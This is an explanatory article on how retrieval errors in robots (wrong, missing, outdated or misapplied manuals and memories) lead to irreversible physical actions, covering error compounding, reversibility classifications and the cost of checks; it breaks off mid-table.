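# Robots that act on retrieved information: how retrieval errors become irreversible physical actions, and what can stop them

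## How robots use retrieved information, and where errors enter

Before they act, some robots search stored information such as appliance manuals, a site's safety rules, records of earlier jobs, or a list of where the robot last saw things. This search, called retrieval, picks the entries that best match the current request and passes them to the model that decides what the robot does. Retrieval came to robotics from text systems, where it lets a language model answer from a collection of documents too large to read at once. In a robot, the process ends in a physical movement, which can do irreparable damage.

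### One shelf, from request to result

Suppose someone asks a household robot to assemble a shelf. The robot reads the brand and product name on the carton and searches a collection of manuals for the assembly instructions. The shelf is a new version whose manual has not been added yet, so the search returns the closest match, the manual for the previous version, which has the same name and almost the same drawings.

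The robot then links the words and diagrams to the actual objects on the floor, a step called grounding. The old manual shows long screws holding small metal brackets to the inside of each side panel. The robot finds long screws in the box, but in the new version these are for fixing the shelf to the wall. The side panels are now thinner and take the short screws.

A planner, usually a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), turns the request and the manual into steps: hold the bracket against the panel, insert a long screw, and drive it until the head sits flush. A policy, the component that turns camera images and a step into motor commands, then moves the arm. The screw goes in straight and its head sits flush, but its point comes out through the white outer face of the panel, leaving a hole that remains even if the screw is removed.

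The only error was in selecting the manual. Every later stage worked correctly. A retrieval error like this can be hard to detect from inside the system because the movement matches the plan and the plan matches the document.

Real systems divide the work in roughly this way. In the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model plans, tracks progress and revises the plan, while learned policies produce the movements. Many of those policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network pretrained on images and text and learn from recorded robot trajectories to output actions. The boundary between planning and movement is shifting. OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra can command the robot's hand directly from camera images, with no tuning for the task. The survey reports an average success rate of 22.48% for it on RoboDojo, a set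 of 42 simulated tasks, against 19.34% for the best trained policy listed. A system that uses a general model this way may have no separate written plan for a checker to read.

### What a similarity score measures

Most of these searches work by resemblance. A neural network turns each stored item into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar content get similar lists. Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial ReMEmbR*, use 768 numbers for each three-second video clip that a warehouse robot records. The query goes through the same treatment, and the computer compares the two lists, usually by cosine similarity:

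$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here *q* is the query and *d* a stored item. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. A top-k search returns the *k* items with the highest scores, called the query's nearest neighbours, where *k* is a small number such as three or five.

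In a simplified example with three numbers instead of 768, the query for the shelf is (3, 4, 0), the old version's manual is (3, 4, 1) and the manual for a desk lamp is (0, 1, 4). The shelf manual scores 25 / (5 × 5.10) = 0.98 and the lamp manual 4 / (5 × 4.12) = 0.19. The search has worked as intended, but the score measures how alike the query and the manual are, not whether a 40 mm screw fits a 16 mm panel. Bhattacharjya, Ju and colleagues (2026) write in *MemoGuard* that "retrieval similarity and execution validity are different properties".

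A plain top-k search also returns results even when the right item is missing. In *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (Temiraliev, Yang and Zhang, 2026), for example, the search returns three manuals for similar pieces when the furniture collection lacks the exact one. A minimum score would exclude the lamp manual but not the manual for the old shelf, which is the dangerous one.

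Small details are the most likely to be lost, because one embedding has to represent a whole page or scene. Yammine and colleagues had this problem when they tried to tell blocked warehouse aisles from clear ones. The embedding of a clip also reflects the background, colours and lighting, so its similarity to any short description is low, and the scores for "blocked" and "empty" are close. They therefore ignored the absolute scores and chose whichever description was closer. On 914 simulated frames, this method recognised 73.8% of the occupied aisles and 68.7% of the clear ones. It did better than the caption-based methods they tried, but still misclassified about one in four occupied aisles as clear.

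Systems compare embeddings for speed, because the computer can calculate those of stored items before it receives a query. A model that reads the query and the document together judges the match better, but it is usually too slow to run over a whole store, so engineers use it, if at all, to re-rank a shortlist. Re-ranking cannot recover a relevant item that the first search left off the shortlist.

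### What robots look up

Robots need retrieval because general knowledge is quickly exhausted when they work with particular objects. *CheckManual* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that should read a microwave's manual before heating bread in it. *RealAppliance* (2025) notes that plans drawn from a model's common sense rarely match the specific appliance. Retrieving past experience also helps. In 29 of 100 episodes in *Externalise the Memory* (2026), an agent succeeded when it could retrieve earlier experience, while all four versions without retrieval failed.

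Manuals are the most familiar kind of retrieved information. *JARVIS* (2026) is a benchmark and agent for following them with a simulated arm and LEGO bricks. The agent receives a picture of each construction step and a camera view from above, locates the bricks, and writes a short program that calls ready-made skills for grasping and placing. Skills designed for the task raised the average score of nine models from 7.88 to 14.71 out of 100, but better grounding did not reliably lead to better assemblies. The agent always had the right manual, so the low scores come entirely from the stages after retrieval. Retrieval errors in a real home would add to these failures.

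Safety rules and operating procedures are a second kind of retrieved information. *SayComply*, by Ginting, Kim and colleagues (2024), shows how much search design matters for them. Its store holds 62 manuals, instructions and files for inspection and office work. The search first finds the two short site instructions most similar to the request, then looks for the best manual among those that the instructions refer to. For logs and tables, where cosine similarity works poorly, a language model picks from a list of titles. In a simulated office with 70 requests, this search found sufficient material for 92.9% of them, against 65.7% for a plain top-3 search. For the other five requests, it missed something the planner needed. The rules were followed in 91.4% of the resulting plans, against 72.9% with the plain search and 32.9% for a planner that had only maps and floor plans. These differences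 are large, but the system's designers wrote the requests themselves. Ginting and colleagues also demonstrated the system with 15 requests on Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, but did not report a success rate.

A robot's episodic memory is a store of records of what it saw and did, which are later retrieved by similarity. Industrial ReMEmbR extends this from one robot to a fleet. Each robot uploads its embeddings with a position and a time, and a language model searches the shared store by content, place or time. If one robot passes clutter in an aisle, the fleet manager can send the next robots another way. The weak point is finding the right moment in the store. On a benchmark of questions about recordings from a university campus, a single-robot version with the same search components found 24.6% of the relevant segments. Its median position error was 66.6 metres, and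 the benchmark only accepts answers within 15 metres.

Robots can also retrieve demonstrations of movement, but a demonstration that looks similar can show the wrong motion. Reaching toward a bowl and drawing back after placing something in it involve the same objects and instruction, but the next motion is the opposite. *Robota-Embed* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the robot's current motion in the query and searches for the four seconds of recording that should come next. Its model ranked a clip from the right episode first 82% of the time, but ranked the right clip itself first only 47% of the time. In a separate test on three simulated tasks, a robot policy succeeded in 47.0% of trials when given no video beforehand. A well-chosen retrieved video raised the success rate to 56.3%, while a random one lowered it to 36.0%.

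The last kind is the remembered location. *EmbodiedLGR* (2026), by Riva, Gargani and colleagues, runs on a physical robot and keeps a graph of objects, with an embedded label, a position and a time for each. The position is where the robot stood when it saw the object, so even a fresh entry only returns the robot to that viewpoint, and it must then find the object with its camera.

### How retrieval goes wrong

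The concern here is accidents, but people can also corrupt a store on purpose. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers such attacks, as does much of *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The seven failure mechanisms in *MemSecBench* are still useful here because most of them need no attacker. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a second list, which reviews 55 studies of software agents and sorts the failures into 36 types. Neither list is about robots, and the labels fit physical cases only roughly.

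| Error | Nearest label in Chen and colleagues | Nearest label in Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | Semantic association | Misaligned memory recall |
| Missing item | None | None for stored material |
| Outdated item | Temporal validity; persistence or update | Outdated memory |
| Contradictory items | Provenance or authority | Knowledge conflict |
| Right item outside its scope | Scope or condition | Misaligned memory recall |
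| Right item, wrong object | Semantic association; action binding | Context ambiguity |

The shelf manual is an example of retrieving the wrong item. Zhou and colleagues describe a driving example, in which an agent with an urban driving task reused a memory from a task that existed only in simulation and violated safety rules as a result. The memory was accurate, but it came from a different task that the search scored as similar.

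Neither list has a row for missing items, perhaps because an absence leaves nothing in the log to classify. Missing items may be the worst case for a robot. Suppose it retrieves the procedure for wiping down a pump but not the separate note that the casing needs an hour to cool. The plan looks complete, and the cleaning pad melts onto the metal. Sometimes the planner fills the gap. With the plain top-3 search in SayComply, 70.0% of plans were compliant and complete, although the search had found sufficient material for only 65.7% of requests. Items can also go missing before any search. A robot that stores captions might describe a scene as "a forklift in a warehouse", and a later search for blocked aisles may miss it because the caption doesn't mention that the forklift was blocking one.

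Outdated items were correct when they were stored, and EmbodiedLGR shows how they accumulate. If the robot sees a known object again within a set distance, it updates the entry. If the object turns up farther away, the robot creates a second entry, and the update rule doesn't remove the first. Both entries can carry the same label, so a search by label scores them equally, and the language model has to pick the later one. If the object is a heatproof mat that has been moved from beside the stove, a robot that trusts the older entry and does not look again sets a hot pan down on bare wood. EmbodiedLGR does record the time of each entry, but according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, typical logs keep the text of an event without its source, its timestamp or any indication of how reliable it is.

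Retrieved documents can contradict each other even when each is sound. Suppose a search returns a service manual that gives one tightening torque for a bolt and a later bulletin that gives a lower one because the manufacturer changed the alloy. If the planner selects the manual's figure because the manual is longer and looks more official, the robot strips the thread. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may instead blend its sources, which in this case would produce a torque that neither document supports.

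A robot can also apply correct information too broadly. *The Memory Trap* (2026) studies this error in software agents. It gives the example of a user who lets an agent skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, which does not authorize unchecked changes to a payment system. In a workshop, the owner might tell a robot to throw out whatever is on the bench after a sawing job. If the robot follows that instruction again a week later, when the bench holds a half-glued model, it could shred the model. The error can arise when the agent records an instruction more broadly than the user worded it. It can also arise when the agent acts on a word-for-word transcript, so keeping fuller records does not eliminate it. An invalid memory is a stored episode that resembles the present situation but whose assumptions no longer hold.

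Finally, the robot may retrieve the right item, read it correctly, and apply it to the wrong thing. The left and right panels of a shelf are often mirror images, and a robot that swaps them will glue the dowels into the wrong faces even though it is following the correct manual. Zhou and colleagues describe the same confusion on computer screens, where "click this button" fails because it could refer to several buttons. The robot may also misread the right item. Ginting and colleagues found that their language model often misread tables of past observations even when the search returned the right ones, though the overall gap between correct retrieval and compliant plans was one request in 70.

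Merging records can change what they mean, a mechanism in Chen and colleagues that applies across the table. EmbodiedLGR averages the positions of nearby sightings with matching labels, so two similar mugs on the same counter, seen one at a time, could be recorded as one mug somewhere between them.

### Why a wrong movement is different from a wrong answer

Someone who reads a wrong answer on a screen can doubt it, look it up elsewhere or ask again before acting on it, so until then the error wastes only a little time. A robot often carries out its plan without anyone checking it first. Software agents can also do direct damage, for instance by deleting a file, but a file may have a backup.

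Feedback helps less when an action can't be undone. SayComply's planner sends the robot one task at a time and plans again after each result. This works well for a drawer that fails to open, because the robot sees that it is still shut and pulls again. With the panel, the feedback arrives after the robot has made the hole. The planner then has to work with a damaged panel that no manual describes, and the agents in *JARVIS* did not reliably recover from their own execution errors even when the parts were loose plastic bricks in a simulator.

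An action is irreversible when neither the robot nor its operators can restore the earlier state. Many robot errors are less severe than this, and formal work on reversibility makes finer distinctions. An irreversible error has to be caught before the robot moves, by a check on the retrieved item, the plan or the command. These checks can also raise false alarms that stop correct actions, and a robot that stops too often is of little use.

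The evidence on how often these errors occur, and on what stops them, comes from sources that differ greatly in what they can show. Proofs are exact but apply only to simplified worlds. Tests of planners without a robot can cover thousands of cases, but they end at the plan. Simulators add the consequences of carrying out the plan, though how well those match real hardware is still an open question. Experiments on physical robots tend to be small, and records from robots in service contain only what somebody wrote down. Trials of automatic checks and human supervisors measure whether anything stops the wrong movement in time.

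## What formal analysis shows about error, irreversibility and checking

The simplest model of a robot that looks things up treats a job as a chain that breaks if any link does. The robot retrieves one item and then carries out *n* steps. Let $p_r$ be the probability that the item is right, $p_g$ the probability that the robot ties a step to the right object, and $p_e$ the probability that it then executes the step correctly. If these events are independent, the chance of getting through the job without an error is

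$$P = p_r \times (p_g \times p_e)^n$$

Suppose retrieval is right 95% of the time, and grounding and execution are each right 99% of the time at each of a job's 12 steps. The probability of success, *P*, is then 0.95 × 0.99²⁴, or about 0.75, so the robot fails about one job in four even though each part seems reliable.

Of 100 such jobs, 5 start with the wrong item and about 20 of the other 95 go wrong later. Perfect retrieval would raise the success rate only to 0.79, while halving the errors in grounding and execution would raise it to 0.84. Retrieval is the smaller problem by this count, though its errors can be harder to notice.

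### A bad document is a common cause

In the formula, $p_r$ stands outside the bracket because the robot searches once. If it searched again before each step, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, the success rate would fall to 0.42. Either way, an average of 0.6 steps per job rest on a wrong item. A single search concentrates these errors, so that out of 100 jobs, 95 have none and 5 have 12 each. Reliability engineers call this kind of fault a common cause.

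A common cause of failure makes otherwise good checks miss the same errors. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%. But if both compare the plan with the same wrong manual, they will miss every error that came from the manual, and so will a third check that uses it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) encountered a software version of this problem in *Can You Undo It?*, which rates how far the actions of AI agents can be undone. Their classifier gave the expected rating in all 738 rule checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so, as they point out, the perfect score shows only that the program follows its rules. In a separate review, Sufi approved ratings, mostly proposed by an AI system, for 148 tools, and only 75 matched the ratings on file. That review had its own errors and can't settle which ratings are right, but it exposed disagreements that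 the 738 checks could not find.

A check on a retrieved item therefore needs some other source of information. For the shelf, that could be the version number on the carton or a measurement of the panel. The validity conditions in MemoGuard are meant to do something similar for stored episodes.

Retrying a failed step doesn't help either when the manual is wrong. *Reversible Execution for Robustness in Embodied AI and Industrial Robots* (Lanese, Schultz and Ulidowski, 2021) describes an industrial arm that backs out of a failed step by running its program in reverse, then repeats the step. Over 200 assemblies, the arm hit 22 errors and fixed 18 of them this way. Retrying works because physical outcomes vary a little, so a peg that jammed once may slide in the next time. But a wrong manual gives the same instruction on every attempt, so the robot would take out the long screw and drive it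 through the panel again.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The product is exact if each probability is conditional on every earlier step having succeeded. But engineers usually have success rates for single steps, each measured from a tidy start.

The product can be too low when errors share a cause other than the document. Suppose all the grounding errors come from one day in a hundred when a lamp is out. Grounding then works throughout every job on the other 99 days, and the success rate is 0.83 instead of 0.75. The product can also be too low when the robot recovers from errors, because the formula counts any error as a failed job. If no assembly had more than one error, recovery raised the number of good assemblies from 178 to 196 out of 200 for the arm that Lanese and colleagues describe.

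It is too optimistic because errors carry over from one step to the next. A step can count as a success and still leave the panel two millimetres out of line, which makes the next step harder. Similarly, *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes software agents that make an unverified assumption at step two and build each later step on it. A retrieval error can also raise the later error rates directly, because a policy trained on correct assemblies has no training examples of a panel with a screw point sticking out of it.

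### How errors compound in imitation learning

The best-known analysis of carried-over error concerns imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting error can grow with the square of the task's length. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,

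$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

Here *J* is the expected total cost of a task with *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$, the learned policy is $\hat{\pi}$, and ε is the learned policy's error rate in situations the expert encountered.

The demonstrations only cover places where the expert went. One mistake can take the policy somewhere else, where it has no example to copy and may keep making mistakes until the end. A mistake at the first step can spoil *T* steps, a mistake at the second *T* − 1, and so on, and these add up to about *T*²/2. If the error rate is one in a thousand per step and, in the worst case, the first mistake spoils everything after it, a task of 100 steps has 4.9 bad steps on average and a task of 200 steps has 18.8, nearly four times as many. If mistakes stayed isolated, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

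Corrective data reduces this growth. In DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, the learned policy controls the robot while the expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy gets into. Each round adds these examples to the training data and retrains the policy. The extra cost then grows as *uTε*, leaving aside a small constant. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method.

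If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, for example by picking up a dropped screw, *u* stays small however long the task is, and the bound grows linearly with *T*. If the expert can't recover, as when a hole has been drilled in the wrong place, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound returns to *T*²ε. The guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible actions.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that with plain copying, error can grow linearly rather than quadratically with task length, even without any corrections. The proof requires training with the logarithmic loss as the measure of error, a deterministic expert whose behaviour the learner can represent, and one policy for all steps. They also trained policies for a simulated walker and an Atari game, and performance did not get worse as the tasks got longer.

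*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) is less encouraging for robots. It proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with task length, even when the expert is smooth and the physical system damps disturbances by itself. The milder bounds depend on matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which a learner can do when choosing between buttons but not when a motor command can take any value. The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations, where the right policy for one destabilises the other. The walker of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, shows that this worst case need not occur. In a robot that retrieves and plans, the milder results fit the planner, which picks from a list of skills, and the harsher one fits the policy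 that moves the arm.

The exponential result covers simple policies. More varied demonstrations can avoid it, and so can action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. But some guarantees for chunking assume that the physical system shrinks a small error before the policy plans again, and Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, found little support for that assumption. Goyal nudged single actions in 12 simulated manipulation tasks and tracked the deviation, usually for 24 steps. In most states the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy replan at each step rarely changed which of the two happened. On a task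 called "square", the median growth in the demonstrations was 0.017 per step, which would compound to about 50% over 24 steps.

### Defining reversibility

Suppose an action takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′. The cost of undoing it is the lowest cost at which a given group of helpers, with the tools they have, can return the world to a state that counts as the same as *s*. If they cannot do so, the cost is infinite and the action is irreversible for that group. Gavšin (2011), in *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, uses a similar scale, from zero to infinity, and remarks that "in practice no action is absolutely reversible".

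*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as irreversible if the robot cannot get back to where it started without outside help. By this definition, pushing an object off a table is irreversible even though a person can pick it up in a second. The stricter sense allows for help from the operators, so it would not cover the fallen object. The paper's definition also treats a state as reversible if the robot has any non-zero chance of getting back, so even a knot that it can untie only once in a thousand attempts qualifies.

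Two recent classifications divide the scale into steps, both for software agents. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes the instructions while the agent is working. A robot that learns halfway through a job that its manual was wrong is in much the same position. They have four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, do not change the world.
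- Reversible actions have an exact inverse.
- Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when an agent cancels a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or none at a tolerable price.

The formula for the first class does not match its verbal description. The formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is true of cutting a cable at a marked point. For robots, the verbal description is the better definition.

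Zhai and colleagues conclude from these definitions that a better planner can't eliminate the waste from a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, or fully meet the new instructions after a wrong irreversible action. To limit the waste, they propose going back to just before the earliest conflicting action that has no exact inverse. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The proofs are short and follow almost directly from the definitions, so their value for a robot depends on classifying each action correctly.

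Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how reversible they are. R0 actions have no effect, R1 actions can be reversed by restoring the earlier state, R2 actions can be compensated for, R3 actions are hard to recover from, and R4 actions are irreversible. Exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, that state can be written back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has already seen or acted on the change.

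### Heat, force, mixing, cutting and injury

The table applies both schemes to physical actions.

| Action | Four-class scheme | Five-class scheme | What decides the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming a pan of water | Compensable | R3 by name, R2 in practice | Time to cool |
| Toasting bread | Irreversible | R4 | Temperature, time and material |
| Pressing on a metal bracket | Reversible or irreversible | R3 or R4 | Whether the metal springs back |
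| Mixing salt into water | Compensable | R3 | Equipment to separate them |
| Mixing salt into dough | Irreversible | R4 | The same |
| Cutting a panel | Irreversible, or compensable with a spare | R3 or R4 | Stock of spare parts |
| Injuring a person | Irreversible | R4 | Nothing the robot can do |

Heat and force fit the classification worst, because an action's class changes with the amount applied. A gripper closing with a certain force is harmless to a steel bracket but cracks a tile. Waghmare and Sufi let the class depend on the details of a command, but the command to close the gripper doesn't specify what the object is made of. The robot has to find that out by grounding, which can also fail.

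The condition about recording the earlier state also applies poorly to physical actions. A complete copy of a file is enough to restore it, but even a perfect scan of a panel cannot replace wood that has been removed. Reversing a physical action also leaves wear. A robot can drive a screw into chipboard and take it out again, but after a few rounds the hole no longer grips, so a sequence of actions that each look reversible can produce an irreversible result.

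For cutting, the class depends on whether the panel can be replaced. If an identical one is in stock, a bad cut wastes a panel and some time. If the panel is a family heirloom, the same cut is irreversible. Injury shouldn't be classed as compensable, even though courts award money for it and bruises heal, because neither undoes what happened to the person. Waghmare and Sufi also keep reversibility separate from severity, a distinction robots need. Blocking a fire exit for ten minutes is dangerous even though it is reversible. Vacuuming a floor, as Gavšin notes, is irreversible and is what the owner wants.

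Taken literally, the five-class scheme would be unusable on a robot. It lists physical changes under R3 and suggests asking before every R3 action, so the robot would need permission to put down a cup. The division Lanese and colleagues use for assembly fits better. A directly reversible operation can be undone by running it backwards. An indirectly reversible one needs a different movement to undo it. For example, a robot that pushed a box away must grip it to pull it back. Cutting and welding are non-reversible. Lanese and colleagues cite a study of 13 industrial cases in which about 76% of operations were reversible. At that rate, about three operations in a typical job of 12 are not reversible.

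Undoing an action can cause new damage if something has changed since. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy after a colleague had edited the file, they erased the colleague's work. Similarly, a robot that goes back to remove a wrong bracket may find books on the shelf, which could fall if it removes the bracket.

### Learning what cannot be undone

No designer can list every irreversible action in advance, so several groups have tried to teach robots to recognize them. In *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007) programmed a real robot to avoid actions that it could not reverse. With proximity sensors added, it began to steer around obstacles, although it had no rule about them. Gavšin developed the idea in two forms. In one, the robot looks up whether reversing the same action worked in similar situations before. In the other, it simulates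 the way back and adds up the effort required. The first form is itself retrieval by similarity, so it can also fail when a situation only looks familiar.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses the order of events to estimate which changes are irreversible. If a vase is always whole first and broken later, the change is probably irreversible, so a model that learns to put events in order also learns roughly which changes can't be undone. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this method for using a single threshold in all situations and for having no way to recover from a bad move. It instead keeps a running estimate of reversibility for each action in each state, and adds a rollback step. Rollback only works if the earlier state can be restored, so it would not help after a robot has cut a cable.

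Xie and colleagues' detector learns from human labels but needs few of them, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. A person can therefore find the turning point in a long recording by repeatedly halving it. On difficult object-manipulation tasks, the agent needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. An agent that learns irreversibility from experience still has to go through some irreversible events first, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

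### When a check is worth its cost

Let *q* be the probability that an action is wrong and *L* the average loss if the robot carries it out. A check catches a share *d* of the wrong actions and also stops a share *f* of the correct ones. Each check costs *c* in delay. Each alarm, true or false, costs a further *A*, because the robot stops and somebody has to look. If that person always decides correctly, the check is worth having when the loss it prevents exceeds what it costs:

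$$q\,d\,L > c + A\,[\,q\,d + (1-q)\,f\,]$$

The last term is often the largest, because most actions are correct. If 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong, a check that detects 90% of wrong actions and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones will catch 9 wrong actions and stop about 49 correct ones. A person who responds to these 58 or so alarms will find nothing wrong about five times out of six.

The check may still be worth running. If each alarm costs $2 of somebody's time and each check costs one cent in delay, the total for 1,000 actions is about $127, and the check pays if a wrong action costs more than about $14 on average. That would justify checking for a ruined panel but not for a misplaced spoon. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, the break-even loss rises to about $124 and fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. An equally accurate check is therefore harder to justify on a more reliable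 robot.

In this case, reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to nearly half. Most checks have a threshold that trades missed errors against false alarms, and methods such as conformal prediction offer a principled way to set it.

Published rates for software agents suggest that 5% is optimistic. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a mechanism that pauses an agent when an input, a confirmation or an authorisation is missing. Over 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, and 75–92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable. If the other 8–25% were all false alarms, a similar check on the 1,000 robot actions would stop between 79 and 248 correct actions to catch 9 wrong ones. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless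 recorded runs and found that their system would have required approval 1,904 times, or for about one action in five.

Checking only the irreversible actions can reduce the burden, since for the others *L* is little more than the effort of undoing them. If 76% of the 1,000 actions are reversible and errors are spread evenly, the number of alarms drops from 58 to 14, though the share that are real stays at 15%.

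Another way is to check the retrieved item once, before the first irreversible step that depends on it. If 5% of items are wrong, as before, and the detection and false-alarm rates are the same, nearly half of the alarms would be real, and the check would delay the job once instead of 12 times. This only works if the check has information that the document lacks. A check that reads the same manual can't detect an error in it (*d* = 0), so under the formula it adds delay without any benefit.

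Pausing to check can itself cause damage when a robot is in the middle of a job. A software agent can usually wait without changing anything, but a robot that pauses to query a step while a pan is on the stove may burn the food. The same check made beforehand might only delay the start.

### The missing inputs

All of these results depend on numbers that can't be derived mathematically, and some are very sensitive to them. If grounding and execution each work 97% of the time instead of 99%, the success rate in the first example falls from 0.75 to 0.46. A hundred trials of a step would produce about one failure at 99% and three at 97%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

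The share of failures that are irreversible is even harder to find. *Learning from Failure* (2026) offers one of the few counts. Two annotators sorted 37 failed robot episodes and judged 8, or 22%, unrecoverable. With so few episodes, the true share for those tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 37%. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the robot could no longer finish the task, so it covers anything from an object out of reach to a broken one.

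Losses are even harder to estimate. A factory's managers know the price of a panel, but the formula also requires the average loss from future errors, including rare injuries that could outweigh everything else in the sum. The available figures also can't be multiplied together to describe any existing robot, because the retrieval rate in SayComply comes from a simulated office, the 76% from industrial assembly, and the blocking rates from software agents.

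## Tests of planners without a robot

Researchers can estimate some of these missing numbers without a robot. They give a planner a request and some retrieved material, then compare its plan with an answer key. Because no robot carries out the plan, they can easily change one thing at a time, such as which manual the planner receives.

### Reading an assembly manual

Temiraliev and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 102 pieces of IKEA furniture, whose manuals consist almost entirely of drawings. For each piece, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had to list which parts connect to which. It always received the type of furniture, the product name, the number of parts, and a picture of all the parts, each numbered. The manuals do not use these numbers, so the model had to work out, for example, that part 3 in the picture is the long rail in one of the drawings. This is a simplified form of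 grounding that uses clean pictures instead of real parts on a floor.

The main score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of connections on the model's list that are correct, and recall is the share of the real connections that the list includes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Temiraliev and colleagues calculated F1 for the connections the model listed, ignoring the order of assembly, and averaged it over all the pieces of furniture. They also counted the pieces for which the model got every connection right. For example, a table with a top and four legs has four connections. If the model lists three and gets two right, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.57.

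| What GPT-4o received | F1 | Pieces entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved material | 0.446 | 3.9% |
| Cover page of the right manual | 0.467 | 6.9% |
| Three manuals for similar pieces | 0.513 | 8.8% |
| The complete right manual | 0.537 | 8.8% |
| The list of connections itself | 0.985 | 94.1% |

The right manual raised F1 by only 0.09, and the number of entirely correct pieces from 4 to 9 out of 102. Three manuals for similar pieces did almost as well, and with so few pieces the 0.024 difference could easily be chance. Even when GPT-4o received the answer, it miscopied it for 6 pieces. These errors barely lowered the score, so most of the loss in the other conditions came from mistakes in working out the connections.

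The search was certain to find the right manual because it matched keywords, and the query contained the exact furniture type and product name under which the researchers had indexed the manuals. They chose this design to isolate what happens after retrieval. The study therefore shows that a planner can misinterpret the right manual, but it gives no evidence on how often a robot would find that manual. In the shelf example, where the old and new versions have the same name, this search would return the old manual as a perfect match.

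F1 fell sharply as the number of parts rose. With the right manual, it averaged 0.74 for pieces with up to five parts, 0.52 for six to ten parts and 0.28 for 11 to 15. F1 depends on the share of connections that are right, so having more connections would not lower it by itself. The model must have found each connection harder to identify when there were more parts. The formula for a whole job used the same grounding rate at every step, so a rate measured on small stools would make it overestimate the chance of success on a wardrobe. Shelves had the lowest average F1 of any type, 0.27. Temiraliev and colleagues attribute this to panels that look alike, but they tested only three shelves, which also had the most parts on average.

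Over the whole collection, GPT-4o listed 743 connections, of which 420 were right, and missed 711 of the 1,131 real ones. Temiraliev and colleagues conclude that its main fault is leaving connections out. Omissions do outnumber false connections, but 43% of the connections it listed were wrong, and a robot would act on those. The robot may glue together two parts that don't belong together, whereas somebody can usually still attach a part left loose by an omission.

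The researchers inspected 30 of the invented connections. Most often the model had extended a pattern too far, for instance by joining all four legs to each other when only neighbouring legs connect. Next most often, it had confused one part with another. The largest group of missed connections (43%) involved dowels, screws and other fasteners hidden inside the furniture, which the drawings of separated parts do not show.

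The best models are now well ahead of GPT-4o and may read drawings much better. The low scores in *JARVIS* do not show whether they do, because those scores also reflect the errors of a simulated arm.

### Commands that look alike and mean the opposite

*Conflict-Aware Memory for Embodied Agents* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied errors in the search itself. The planner keeps a store of past requests, each with the goal the robot achieved. When someone asks it to turn on the hall light, the search may return an old request to turn the light off, because the two requests share nearly all their words and have very similar embeddings. The planner may then copy the stored goal and switch the light off. On average, 1.8 of the ten best matches conflicted with the request.

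The tests cover a café, a canteen, a kitchen and a lounge, with 200 entries for each. Half of the entries are images, which a model summarises as text. The planner writes its goal as a short logical formula, and interpretation accuracy is the percentage of formulas that match the answer key. In every condition the planner saw one fixed example. Ordinary retrieval added the five best matches from the store, and the third condition removed any that conflicted with the request. GPT-4o had these accuracies:

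| Setting | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
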